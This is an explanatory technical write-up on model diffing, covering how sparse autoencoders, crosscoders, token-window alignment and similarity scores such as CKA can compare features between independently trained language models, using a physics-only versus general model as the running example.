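# Matching features across independently trained neural networks with different data

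## What changes when two models have no common parent

Model diffing is the comparison of two neural networks' internal representations to find what one network represents and the other does not. The name comes from software, where a "diff" lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) credits a team at OpenAI with first posing the problem in 2018. Most work since then compares a language model with a fine-tuned version of itself, which is the same model after a much shorter round of further training on chosen examples. Researchers know far less about how to compare models that start from different random weights and learn from different text.

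The question matters in practice when someone trains a model from scratch on, for example, only physics text, so that it learns little about people, and wants to list the concepts it lacks that a general model trained on broad data has, perhaps flattery or bluffing. Testing the restricted model's behaviour covers only the concepts somebody thought to test, whereas model diffing can in principle find others. No published study appears to have carried out this comparison from start to finish, so most of the evidence comes from similar cases and has to be applied with care.

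### Activations, features and dictionaries

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. The length of this vector is the model's width. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) examined Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. It has 26 layers and a width of 1,152, so every token produces 1,152 numbers at each layer.

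Those numbers rarely mean much one at a time. The usual working assumption, the linear representation hypothesis, is that each feature (a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this passage is in French") corresponds to a direction in the space of activations. An activation x is then roughly a weighted sum of the directions of whatever features are present:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

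Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly it is present. On any one token, almost all the fᵢ are zero.

Networks seem to have many more features than dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied this in small networks with synthetic data and named it superposition. A linear network of width m can hold at most m features at right angles to one another, and it discards the rest. A nonlinear network can fit in more by letting the directions overlap and filtering out the interference, which works as long as few features are active at once. By the theory in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), a single layer can store exponentially many features relative to its neurons when features are sparse enough, but its capacity is still finite. In the toy networks of *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), the number of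 represented features rises with width until all of them fit, and in narrower networks some get no proper direction. Width and the statistics of the data both affect which features are left out, and a physics model may differ from a general model in both.

Since the directions outnumber the dimensions, nobody can read them off an activation by simple algebra. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to learn them. Its encoder turns an activation x into a long list of strengths f, mostly zeros, and its decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds up the results to give a reconstruction x̂. Training minimises

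L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ|dᵢ|

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second penalizes every direction in use, in proportion to its strength and length, and λ sets the size of that penalty. Many recent SAEs drop the second term and keep only the k largest strengths. The learned set of directions is called a dictionary, and each entry is a latent. Chopra used dictionaries of 16,384 to 262,144 latents for those 1,152 dimensions. A latent is a product of the SAE's training and may not match a feature that the model itself uses. Much of the difficulty with unrelated models comes from treating the two as the same.

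### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey and colleagues proposed the crosscoder, an SAE that learns from two or more models at once. Both models process the same text, which gives a pair of activations xA and xB for each token. Each model has its own encoder matrix, EA or EB. The crosscoder adds the two encoder outputs and sets negative values to zero:

f = ReLU(EA xA + EB xB + b)

That single list of strengths then goes through two decoders, one per model. So latent i has one strength on a given token but two directions, dA for the first model and dB for the second. The loss, as Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write it for two models, sums both reconstruction errors:

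L = |xA − x̂A|² + |xB − x̂B|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(|dAᵢ| + |dBᵢ|)

Because the last term adds the two lengths, merging two latents that each write to a different model doesn't lower the penalty. Suppose two latents always fire together at strength 1, one writing only to model A with length 1 and the other only to model B with length 1. Their combined penalty is 2. A single merged latent that writes to both models also has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the loss instead treated the two decoder directions as one long vector, the merged latent's penalty would be only √2, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues report that this version of the loss does not produce latents exclusive to one model.

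After training, the standard way to sort latents is the relative decoder norm:

R = |dA| / (|dA| + |dB|)

Suppose model A is the physics model, with an unrealistically small width of 2, and model B is a general model with a width of 3. One latent fires when an equation is about to follow. Its directions are dA = (3, 4), of length 5, and dB = (2, 4, 4), of length 6, so R = 5/(5 + 6), or about 0.45. Both models use this latent, so it counts as shared. Another latent fires when somebody is apologising. Its directions are dA = (0.06, 0.08), of length 0.1, and dB = (2, 3, 6), of length 7, so R = 0.1/(0.1 + 7), or about 0.01, and the latent counts as exclusive to the general model. An R near 1 would make it exclusive to the physics model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues set the cut-offs for exclusive latents at 0.05 and 0.95.

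R depends only on lengths, so it can compare models of different widths, though width still affects its value. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses a version that divides each length by the square root of the model's width, which changes R for the equation latent above from 0.45 to 0.51. A tiny length doesn't prove that a feature is absent, because the sparsity penalty alone can shrink a decoder vector to zero.

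### What a common parent supplies

In the first demonstration, Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative norms fell into three distinct groups: shared, exclusive to the base model, and exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Each exclusive group held between four and five thousand latents. The shared latents almost always had closely aligned directions in the two models. But these two models were already alike in many ways, and different steps of the method depend on different similarities.

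Pairing the activations depends on the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. A fine-tuned model normally keeps its parent's tokenizer, so the fortieth token of a text is the same in both models. A model trained from scratch on physics might have its own tokenizer, with "Hamiltonian" as one token where the general model has three. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), the first crosscoder comparison across architectures, handled this by growing a window of tokens in each model until both windows covered the same text. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) extended the procedure to four models and took the activation at the last token of each window. This works but skips the earlier tokens in the longer windows.

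Layer 13 of a base model is the obvious match for layer 13 of its chat version, but Lindsey and colleagues warn that when models are very different, it may be unclear which layers correspond. They compared ten layers from each of three models of increasing size, and found that the middle layers of the smallest model shared one set of features while the middle layers of the two larger models shared another. If a crosscoder is trained only on layer 12 of each model, a feature that one model computes at layer 10 and the other at layer 14 could easily be mistaken for a feature that only one of them has.

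The largest benefit of a common parent is probably that fine-tuning barely moves the directions. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks and measured the cosine similarity between activations before and after (1 means the same direction, 0 means at right angles). The average was at least 0.96 at all three layers tested. Researchers can therefore skip translating one model's directions into the other's, which unrelated models would require. In *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) applied SAEs trained on base models to the chat versions without changing the SAEs. This worked surprisingly well for Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B. It failed for Gemma v1 2B, where fine-tuning had made unusually large changes to the weights, which suggests that transfer depends on the two sets of weights staying close.

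Crosscoders also benefit from a common parent. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) gave the base and chat halves of their crosscoders identical starting weights, which makes sense when the two models already nearly agree. In the crosscoder trained with the penalty described above, 53,569 of 73,728 latents were classified as shared, and 90% of those had a cosine above 0.9 between their two directions.

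Two models trained separately have no common set of axes, because nothing in training ties the seventh number in one model's activation to the seventh number in the other's. The cosine between dA and dB therefore has no clear meaning, even when the widths match. This makes one of the more relevant experiments hard to interpret. Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, trained two five-layer models from scratch on the same billion or so tokens of code, scientific text and stories. One was a dense model and the other a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its sub-networks. A standard crosscoder classed many latents as shared although their two directions had a cosine near zero. The researchers took this as a sign that the crosscoder overstates what the models have in common. They may well be right, but separately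 trained networks could give cosines near zero even if every latent were a perfect match, so the cosines alone cannot show whether the crosscoder is overstating the overlap.

Finally, a common parent keeps most features the same, which makes the differences easier to see. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, tested six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and found that base-model SAEs reconstruct the chat models' activations with only 7 to 9% degradation. They argue that fine-tuning mostly changes when existing features fire. In a mathematics example from *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026), just 100 SAE dimensions accounted for a quarter of all the change. Although the dictionary still applies after fine-tuning, the strengths of its latents can change considerably. When Chopra compared these strengths instead of the raw activations, similarity in a late layer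 dropped as low as 0.557, against 0.960 for the activations.

When a fine-tuned model and its base share nearly all their latents, an exclusive latent stands out, and fine-tuning is its most likely cause. Chaudhari and colleagues found that their relative norms did not form three clear groups, and the penalty settings that had worked for fine-tuned pairs gave poor reconstructions. With loose cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.7, about 18% of the latents in their best crosscoder (4,136 of 23,076) counted as exclusive to one model, compared with under 1% for Claude 3 Sonnet and its base. This comparison is rough because the cut-offs and crosscoder designs differed, but the 18% arose even though the dense model and the mixture of experts had been trained on exactly the same text.

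### Three things "the models share features" can mean

Saying that two models share features needs little clarification for a fine-tuned pair, but for unrelated models it can mean at least three different things, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for another.

The weakest claim is that the same information is present, meaning that some procedure, however complicated, can recover the property from either model's activations. If the physics model's activations still separate apologies from other text, then reporting that it has no such concept would be a false absence. Jiralerspong and Bricken compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party that was exclusive to Qwen. This means that Llama has no direct linear counterpart to Qwen's direction, but, as they say, it does not make Llama unaware of the concept.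 However, the presence of information is a very easy test to pass. The raw text also contains the information about whether its author is apologising, and a powerful enough classifier will find it there, but nobody would say that a text file represents apology.

A more demanding claim is that the same directions exist up to a linear map. That requires a matrix T and a constant vector c such that xB ≈ T xA + c, where T maps each feature's direction in model A to its direction in model B. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, fitted such maps between language models and used them to transfer SAE weights between models of different sizes. They concluded that small and large models learn highly similar spaces.

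Two models with the same features need not be related by a linear map if the features are in superposition. Suppose two models of width 2 each represent the same three features, one active at a time. Model A gives them the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, 0.7), while model B uses (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.7, −0.7). In either model, one can tell from the activation which feature is active. But the only matrix that maps the first two directions correctly is the identity, which leaves (0.7, 0.7) unchanged, at right angles to model B's direction for the third feature.

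*Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) shows something similar in small trained networks. The experiment used pairs of toy networks trained on 64 synthetic features, with 8, 16 or 32 neurons to represent them. The networks in each pair differed only in their random seed. Where both networks represented the same features, they spread them over their neurons differently: for almost every neuron, the best match in the other network had a correlation below 0.5. Linear regression from one network to the other improved when it used the first network's SAE latents instead of its raw neurons. This is what the example above would lead us to expect, because once the overlapping directions are separated, a linear map can send each one to the matching direction in the other network.

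The strictest claim is that individual latents recur, so that each latent in one model's dictionary has a counterpart in the other's. This can fail for reasons unrelated to the models. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that SAEs trained on the same model and data but from different random seeds learn different sets of latents. They suggest treating a dictionary as one of several useful ways to divide up the activation space. Since two dictionaries for the same model can disagree, a latent with no counterpart in another model's dictionary is only weak evidence that the other model lacks the corresponding feature.

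Features can also appear to recur because of how the method is designed. A crosscoder has one list of latents for both models, so every latent has an entry in each. Ognev and colleagues extended this idea by training a single dictionary for four unrelated models of about a billion parameters each, and it kept 96.6% of the explained variance that separate SAEs achieved. The result is impressive, but they claim only that such a dictionary can be learned for those four models.

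### Where the universality hypothesis fits

The universality hypothesis motivates much of this work. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) describes it as the proposal that different networks trained on comparable data converge on a common set of concepts and circuits. The hypothesis is about what training does, whereas the three kinds of sharing describe how a given pair of models turned out, and none of them reliably shows whether the two models learned the same features. Two networks may carry the same information without having learned the same features, because neither has discarded the input. A linear map may fail to align two networks that did learn the same features, as in the width-2 example. Latents may fail to recur because of the SAE's seed even when the underlying features are universal, or appear to recur because the crosscoder's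 design guarantees it.

The evidence for the hypothesis was mixed from early on. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on the same data, changing only the seed. Their accuracies fell within 0.2 percentage points of each other. Many first-layer neurons had a near-perfect counterpart in another network, but for others the best correlation was around 0.3. Groups of neurons often covered the same small subspace in different networks but divided it differently. For example, one network might use six neurons for faces where another uses five, leaving the sixth without a partner. These are neurons in vision models, so the numbers do not carry over to latents in language models. The pattern is still a useful warning, because convergence was only partial under conditions about as favourable as possible.

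A physics model and a general model do not meet those conditions. The universality hypothesis applies to "comparable data", and here the data differ on purpose, so it does not predict whether the physics model represents apology. Physics text still contains some social language, because physicists thank their colleagues and dispute each other's results in it. A feature may therefore be rare in the training data without being missing from it, and rarity affects both whether a network of limited width represents the feature and which other features it has to overlap with.

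Different training data adds another possible cause of mismatched features. The general model may have an exclusive latent because the feature didn't help the other model predict physics text, but the cause could also be a difference in architecture or seed, or the way the dictionary happened to split features. The toy networks of Longon and colleagues give some idea of the seed's effect. Paired networks trained on the same data both represented nearly all 64 features when they had 32 neurons, but had few represented features in common when they had 8. So before attributing the missing apology latent to the physics text, one would want to know how often such a latent goes missing between two general models that differ only in seed.

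## Choosing the models, the controls and the text

We can't attribute a missing apology latent to the physics text until we rule out the other differences between the two models. Besides seed and architecture, they may differ in tokenizer, length of training and how clean their text was. Training both models with the same architecture, tokenizer and recipe can remove several of these differences. Chance is harder to deal with, because measuring its effect requires training more models.

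### Four models instead of two

An experiment needs at least four models to measure how much features differ by chance. Two are general models, G1 and G2, trained on the same data from different seeds. The other two are physics models, P1 and P2, trained in the same way on physics text.

| Pair | What differs | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| G1 and G2 | seed | how much general models vary by chance |
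| P1 and P2 | seed | how much physics models vary by chance |
| either G and either P | seed and data | chance plus the effect of the data |

If G1 and G2 disagree on 15% of their features, and G1 and P1 disagree on 18%, then the physics text explains very little of the disagreement between G1 and P1. Without G2, someone would probably have attributed the whole 18% to the physics text.

The extra models also reduce false discoveries of individual features. A borderline feature might appear in any given model with probability p, regardless of the model's training data. With one model of each kind, the chance of finding it in G1 but not in P1 is p(1 − p), which is at most 1/4. With two of each kind, the chance of finding it in both general models and neither physics model is p²(1 − p)², which is at most 1/16. So 1,000 borderline features could produce about 250 false discoveries with two models,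 about 60 with four, and about 16 with a third seed on each side.

This calculation assumes that the results for the four models are independent. They aren't if they all come from a single dictionary, because a dictionary that misses a feature in P1 may miss it in P2 for the same reason. The dictionary therefore also needs retraining from other seeds, especially since *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports a case where only 30% of features recurred across seeds.

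Training twice as many models is affordable if they are small. In *Wieszcz-XIX*, Kocur (2026) trained Polish models of 47, 107 and 349 million parameters from scratch for about $104. All three had the same data, number of steps and seed, so that only size varied. Giving P1 and G1 the same seed would also be reasonable, since they would then start from identical weights, but the second seed is still needed to show how much the results would change from a different start.

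Matching the amount of training is difficult because specialised text is scarce. If there are 20 billion tokens of physics text and 100 billion of general text, the physics model needs five passes through its text to train on as many tokens as the general model. Repeated text helps, but less than new text would. A cleaner control is to cut the general corpus to 20 billion tokens and train the general model on it five times too, which makes the comparison fairer even though the general model is worse.

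### Historical models

Each existing pair of models supplies part of this design. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie-1930, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. It also describes a "modern twin" with the same architecture, trained on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. The twin's model card, talkie-lm's *talkie-web-13b-base*, also lists 260 billion training tokens and gives controlled comparisons as the twin's purpose. The two models therefore match in architecture, size and amount of training. However, there is only one 13B base model of each kind, so comparing them cannot show how much of a difference is due to the seed.

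This pair is useful for model diffing because some of the answers are known in advance. A model trained only on text from 1930 or earlier should have no features for web addresses or computer viruses. A method that doesn't report such features as exclusive to the modern twin is probably not working.

talkie's training data includes some text written after 1930. Modern text can get in through misdated documents, or through old books with new introductions and footnotes, and the classifier that Levine and colleagues built to catch it missed some. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. The 13B model has also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. So if a crosscoder found a United Nations latent shared by both models, that match might well be correct.

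Scanning errors are probably a bigger problem. Everything in the corpus was originally on paper, and standard optical character recognition (OCR) software makes many mistakes on old print. In controlled experiments, models trained on standard OCR text reached 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts with the same computing power. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. So talkie has in effect had less training than its twin, as well as different training text, and it might have learned some of the features it lacks if its copies of the same books had been cleaner. It may also have features for garbled print that the twin lacks, and these would come from scanning errors rather than from the period.

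A suitable control for this would be two models trained on the same old books, one using text from scans and the other using human transcriptions. Any differences between their features, beyond those a change of seed produces, would be due to transcription. The 30% figure comes from models of roughly this kind, but nobody seems to have compared their features.

The benchmark results also mix the effects of different data and different quality. On average, talkie scores below its twin, and removing questions that would make no sense in 1930 roughly halves the gap. The two do similarly well on core language understanding and numeracy. Levine and colleagues suspect that OCR errors and a different mix of subjects explain at least some of the remaining gap.

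A restricted corpus can also be lopsided. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well language models represent the past, found talkie only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade. The paper notes that talkie's text covers 1831 to 1930 but probably leans towards the later years, when publishers produced more books. Likewise, a physics corpus might consist mostly of recent papers from a few busy subfields.

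A comparison of the talkie pair should use the base models. The chat version was trained further, with Anthropic's Claude models judging its answers and taking part in practice conversations, and Levine and colleagues accept that this makes its behaviour less true to the period.

Other historical models have no twin, but their makers did more to check that the training text stayed within its date limit. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They removed library ownership stamps, web addresses and editors' credits that had been added to the old texts later. Kocur, whose corpus stops at 1918, found 13 scans from a lending collection that holds modern editions. The catalogue's date field had flagged none of these scans. Kocur estimates that, after cleaning, later text from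 one of the two sources still made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. A physics corpus would also contain some text that isn't physics, such as jokes in lecture notes or comment threads under web articles.

Both projects also tested the finished models for signs of later knowledge, using a measure that works across tokenizers. A model gives each piece of text a probability, and the less likely it finds the text, the more bits it needs to encode it. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes gives

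bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the text) / (number of bytes)

The number of tokens doesn't appear in this formula, so models with different tokenizers can be compared directly. Kocur's largest model needed about 3.1 more bits per byte for vocabulary from after 1918 than for vocabulary of the period. For a ten-byte word, that is 31 bits, which makes the later word about two billion times less probable. Two modern Polish models showed no such gap. Before anyone trained a dictionary, a similar test on a physics model, with apologies and flattery in place of modern words, would show whether the restriction worked. It wouldn't show whether the model has the features, since a model can assign a phrase low probability and still represent its meaning.

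### Models with one topic filtered out

Filtering gives a cleaner comparison than collecting old books, because both models learn from the same sources. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text about dangerous biology would keep a model from learning it. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters and identical architecture on 550 billion tokens each. They left the baseline model's data unfiltered. For the strongly filtered model, they removed every document that contained two or more terms from a keyword list. This removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase.

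The weakly filtered model had the same filtering in the main phase. In the final phase, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones, so only 4.96% were removed. The two filtered models are therefore not seed copies of each other. Both filtered runs also repeated a little text to reach 550 billion tokens, but this mismatch is tiny compared with talkie's scanning errors.

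The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology and about as well as the baseline on unrelated tasks. They still did poorly on the biology questions after up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the missing material, which is good evidence that the filter removed knowledge rather than suppressing it. But it may not have removed features. The filtered models could still use the missing information when the prompt contained it, so they must have represented some of it while processing the prompt.

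The two models' data are very similar, which is a drawback for model diffing. More than 90% of the documents are the same, and the missing ones are mostly technical. A method might find the few features that differ here and still do badly on a physics model, whose training data would leave out most of ordinary social life. The talkie pair has a large difference in data but also a lot of noise, so it would make sense to try a method on both pairs.

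Nobody seems to have published a feature comparison of the talkie pair. O'Brien and colleagues tested their models' behaviour, and released the models partly so that others could study how removing data affects a model's internal mechanisms. It is unclear whether anyone has used them to compare features. For now, these pairs are useful for testing the method but are not evidence that it works.

### What text to feed both models

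Model diffing uses text to train the dictionary and again to see when each latent fires. The choice of text at each step affects which features look exclusive to one model.

*SAEs are highly dataset dependent* shows most clearly that a dictionary depends on the text used to train it. It studies Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, a small chat model from Alibaba. Earlier work had found a direction in the activations of chat models that is linked to refusing requests. SAEs trained on the model's activations for web text could not rebuild this direction from a few interpretable latents. An SAE trained on chat data did better, and its latents were also more useful for steering the model's refusals. The model was the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from the text. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also found that SAEs trained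 on different datasets were only partly similar, in this case for Pythia-70m, another small model.

For a physics model, a dictionary trained only on physics text could easily have no latent for apology, even for the general model, and one trained only on novels could lack latents for physics concepts. The sensible choice is a mixture, such as equal parts of physics, general web text and conversation. Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations, half from web text and half from chatbot conversations. Adding many apologies to the mixture to be sure of catching them could backfire. One guess in the comments on the refusal study is that a very narrow dataset would make the SAE split a concept into many overly specific latents.

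The amount of text also matters. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that extra training data brings diminishing returns, and that an SAE can function well without its features being reproducible. Judging latents on too little text can also make many of them falsely appear absent from a model. Ognev and colleagues counted which of their four models used each latent on at least 0.1% of tokens. Of the latents that looked specific to one model at 20,000 tokens, only 22% still did at 100,000. Another 36% were shared, and the remaining 42% fell below the threshold for every model.

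Once the dictionary is trained, it helps to look separately at text of different origins, because the same result can mean different things.

A latent that fires on physics text only in the general model is fairly strong evidence that the models differ, because the physics model was also trained on such text and apparently did not learn the feature. But physics papers contain few apologies and hardly any flattery, so most of the features of interest will never fire on them. A latent's failure to fire on this text is therefore almost no evidence about whether a model has learned the feature.

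Conversations and novels, which only the general model was trained on, contain plenty of both. But everything about this text is unfamiliar to the physics model, including the vocabulary, the punctuation and the short replies. The physics model might have an apology feature that doesn't fire on "omg so sorry" because it learned to recognise "we regret the error". Differences on this kind of text are therefore a good source of candidates, but weak evidence that a feature is absent.

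Text that neither model was trained on can help separate these explanations, such as newly written dialogue about an invented place, using words that are common in both corpora. Neither model can have memorised it, so a difference is more likely to reflect what the models represent in general. The general model will still have seen more dialogue in training. If the text is too strange, for example in a language neither model was trained on, their failure to represent apology is little evidence of what they have learned. The most useful text is probably apology written in the style of a physics paper, paired with sentences that report the same facts without apologising.

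Another risk of long passages is that a model may learn about a concept from the passage itself. The filtered biology models could use information from their prompts, and talkie can write some very simple Python programs after seeing examples, although its training text predates digital computers. Similarly, a physics model given three pages of people apologising may learn something about apology from those pages. Short passages reduce this effect, and comparing results from the start and end of a long passage would show how large it is.

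### Pairing the activations

Once the models and text are chosen, each activation from one model must be paired with one from the other. This requires deciding which layers to compare, how to scale the activations, and which tokens to pair.

If both models have the same architecture, the same layer number is a natural starting point, though the layers may not match. For different architectures, Jiralerspong and Bricken took layers from the middle of each model. Ognev and colleagues worked about 85% of the way through, and also tried the halfway point. When they used one model's latents to rebuild another model's activations, they recovered 65% of the variance at the halfway point and 60% at the later depth. The best depth for a restricted model is unknown, so several are worth trying.

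Scale matters because dictionaries learn by reducing squared error. If one model's activations are 1,000 times longer than another's, the same relative error counts a million times more, and training will barely fit the other model. Typical activation lengths differed by three orders of magnitude across Ognev and colleagues' four models. The model with the largest scale can also dominate a crosscoder's selection of which latents fire. When Ognev and colleagues added up the four models' raw scores for each latent, Google's Gemma supplied 93% of the total. They then rescaled the scores to give each model equal influence.

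Jiralerspong and Bricken instead multiply each model's activations by a constant, chosen so that the median length becomes √((d₁ + d₂)/2), where d₁ and d₂ are the two models' widths. For widths of 4,096 and 2,880, that is about 59. If a model's median length were 20, they would multiply all its activations by 2.95, which keeps their relative lengths the same. They use the median because a few activations can be enormous. In Qwen, some are ten times the median length, especially at the first token of a text. At each training step, they leave out any activation more than twice as long as the median for that batch.

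With a restricted model, that last rule could discard some of the tokens the comparison is about, because unfamiliar text may produce unusually long activations. Counting the discarded tokens separately for each kind of text would show whether this happens.

Pairing tokens is trivial if both models use the same tokenizer, which is a good reason to train the restricted model with the general model's tokenizer. But a tokenizer reflects the text it was built from. Luo and colleagues built a new one with 32,000 entries to keep modern vocabulary out of their 1913 model. A physics model with a general tokenizer would have entries for emoji and slang that never appeared in its training data, and its response to those tokens would be close to random.

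With different tokenizers, the window method from the first crosscoder comparison across architectures does the pairing. Take the sentence "We regret the 1989 error." and suppose that the physics model cuts it into six tokens and the general model into eight:

| Physics model | General model | Activations paired |
|---|---|---|
| We | We | "We" with "We" |
| regret | reg + ret | "regret" with "ret" |
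| the | the | "the" with "the" |
| 1989 | 198 + 9 | "1989" with "9" |
| error | error | "error" with "error" |
| . | . | "." with "." |

The procedure first compares "We" with "We", which match. Next it compares "regret" with "reg". These differ, so it extends the side with the shorter text. The general model's side becomes "reg" + "ret", the two sides match, and the window closes. The year works the same way. If the physics model had instead split the year into "19" and "89", the procedure would have had to extend both sides before they matched.

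The method keeps only the last token of each window because these models process text from left to right. At "9", both models have processed the same text, but at "198" the general model hasn't processed the final digit, so its activation there has no proper counterpart in the other model. The comparison therefore misses any feature that fires only at "reg" or "198".

This works very well on ordinary text. Jiralerspong and Bricken aligned more than 99% of 1,000 sample texts for each of their two pairs of models. Most failures were chat texts with unusual characters, such as curly quotation marks, emoji, arrows and box-drawing symbols. Ognev and colleagues ignored differences in capitals and spacing and gave up on any window longer than 16 tokens. Of their 4 million windows, 93% contained just one token from each of the four models. Nine of about 11,500 chunks of text failed, seven because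 of scripts such as Khmer and Hebrew and two because of 17-digit strings in article identifiers.

These rates come from web text and chats, but physics papers are full of arrows, operators and long numbers. When a window fails, both versions of the method also discard the rest of that chunk of text, so a failure in an equation could remove the paragraph after it. Anyone working with physics text should measure the failure rate again and check what was lost.

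## Measuring how similar the two models are overall

Once we have paired activations, the comparison that takes the least compute is a single score for how similar the two models are. This score can show which layers and kinds of text to examine more closely before training a dictionary, but it can't identify the particular features that differ.

The two models' activations have no common axes, so similarity scores compare relationships between texts instead. For example, if two apologies have similar activations in model A, the score reflects whether they also do in model B. Each pair of texts is compared within one model at a time, using only that model's own axes.

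### CKA and neighbour overlap

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed comparing networks with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is now a standard score. To compute it for n texts, first subtract each model's average activation from all its activations. Then take the dot product of every pair of activations within model A. This fills an n × n table K, with large entries where the model treats two texts alike. Doing the same for model B gives a table L. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, read as long lists of numbers:

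CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² × Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ²)

A score of 1 means that the tables are proportional. The models can have different widths, since both tables are n × n. Rotating all of one model's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, leaves CKA unchanged, but stretching only some directions changes it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity because a score that ignored every invertible linear change would give the same result for any model with at least as many dimensions as there are texts.

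The other common score is the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each text i, list the k texts whose activations are closest to it in model A, and make the same list for model B. The score is the fraction of the list that the two models have in common, averaged over all texts:

overlap = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

Distances matter here only for deciding which texts make the list. The two scores can therefore disagree badly, as in this example with six texts and activations of width 1:

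| Text | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| first apology | 0 | 10 |
| second apology | 1 | 11 |
| first equation | 10 | 0 |
| second equation | 11 | 1 |
| first recipe | 20 | 20 |
| second recipe | 21 | 21 |

In both models, the nearest neighbour of every text is the other text of the same kind, so the overlap at k = 1 is 1, the maximum. But the first apology is 20 away from the first recipe in model A and 10 away in model B, and CKA is only 0.25.

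Neither score is very informative about single features. Suppose the physics model and the general model have the same 100 features, all independent, equally strong and at right angles, and the general model also has a feature for apology. CKA is then √(100/101), or 0.995. Suppose instead that both models have the same two features, apology and equation. The physics model represents them equally strongly, while the general model represents apology five times as strongly as equation. CKA falls to 0.73, although neither model lacks a feature that the other has. So neither a high score nor a low one shows whether a feature is missing from one of the models, which is the kind of difference model diffing is meant to find.

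### What counts as zero

Two unrelated models don't get a CKA of zero. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that the chance level rises with the models' width relative to the number of texts. In a space with many dimensions, even random tables look somewhat alike. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give an exact formula for the average score after randomly re-pairing the texts:

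chance CKA = √(D_A × D_B) / (n − 1)

Here D is a model's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions over which its activations spread out. If both models have an effective dimension of 300, the chance level is 0.29 for 1,024 texts and 0.003 for 100,000. For neighbour overlap, the chance level is k/(n − 1), or about 0.01 for k = 10 and 1,024 texts, regardless of the models' width.

Using more text is the simplest way to reduce chance agreement in CKA, and the computation stays manageable. If the rows of X and Y are the two models' centred activations, CKA can be computed as |YᵀX|² / (|XᵀX| |YᵀY|), where |·| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The dimensions of these products are set by the models' widths, so 100,000 activations don't require a matrix with 100,000 rows and columns. Chance agreement can still differ between pairs of models with the same width, because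 a physics model, for example, might spread conversation over fewer directions than a general model does.

Searching for the best-matching pair of layers also inflates the score. Many studies compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 26-layer models have 676 pairs of layers, and the highest of 676 scores produced by chance will be well above a typical one.

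Gröger and colleagues correct for both problems by shuffling the pairing. They leave model A's activations alone and randomly reorder model B's, so that A's activation for an apology might now be paired with B's activation for a recipe. This destroys any real correspondence but keeps everything else about the two models. They compute the score again, repeat this 200 times, and add the real score to the list. The threshold τ is the value that about 95% of the list doesn't exceed. The calibrated score is then

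calibrated score = max((raw score − τ) / (1 − τ), 0)

For a raw CKA of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30, this gives (0.40 − 0.30)/(1 − 0.30), or about 0.14. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1. If a study reports the score for the best pair of layers, each shuffle must apply the same reordering to every layer and then select the best pair again, so that the threshold accounts for how much selecting the best pair raises the score.

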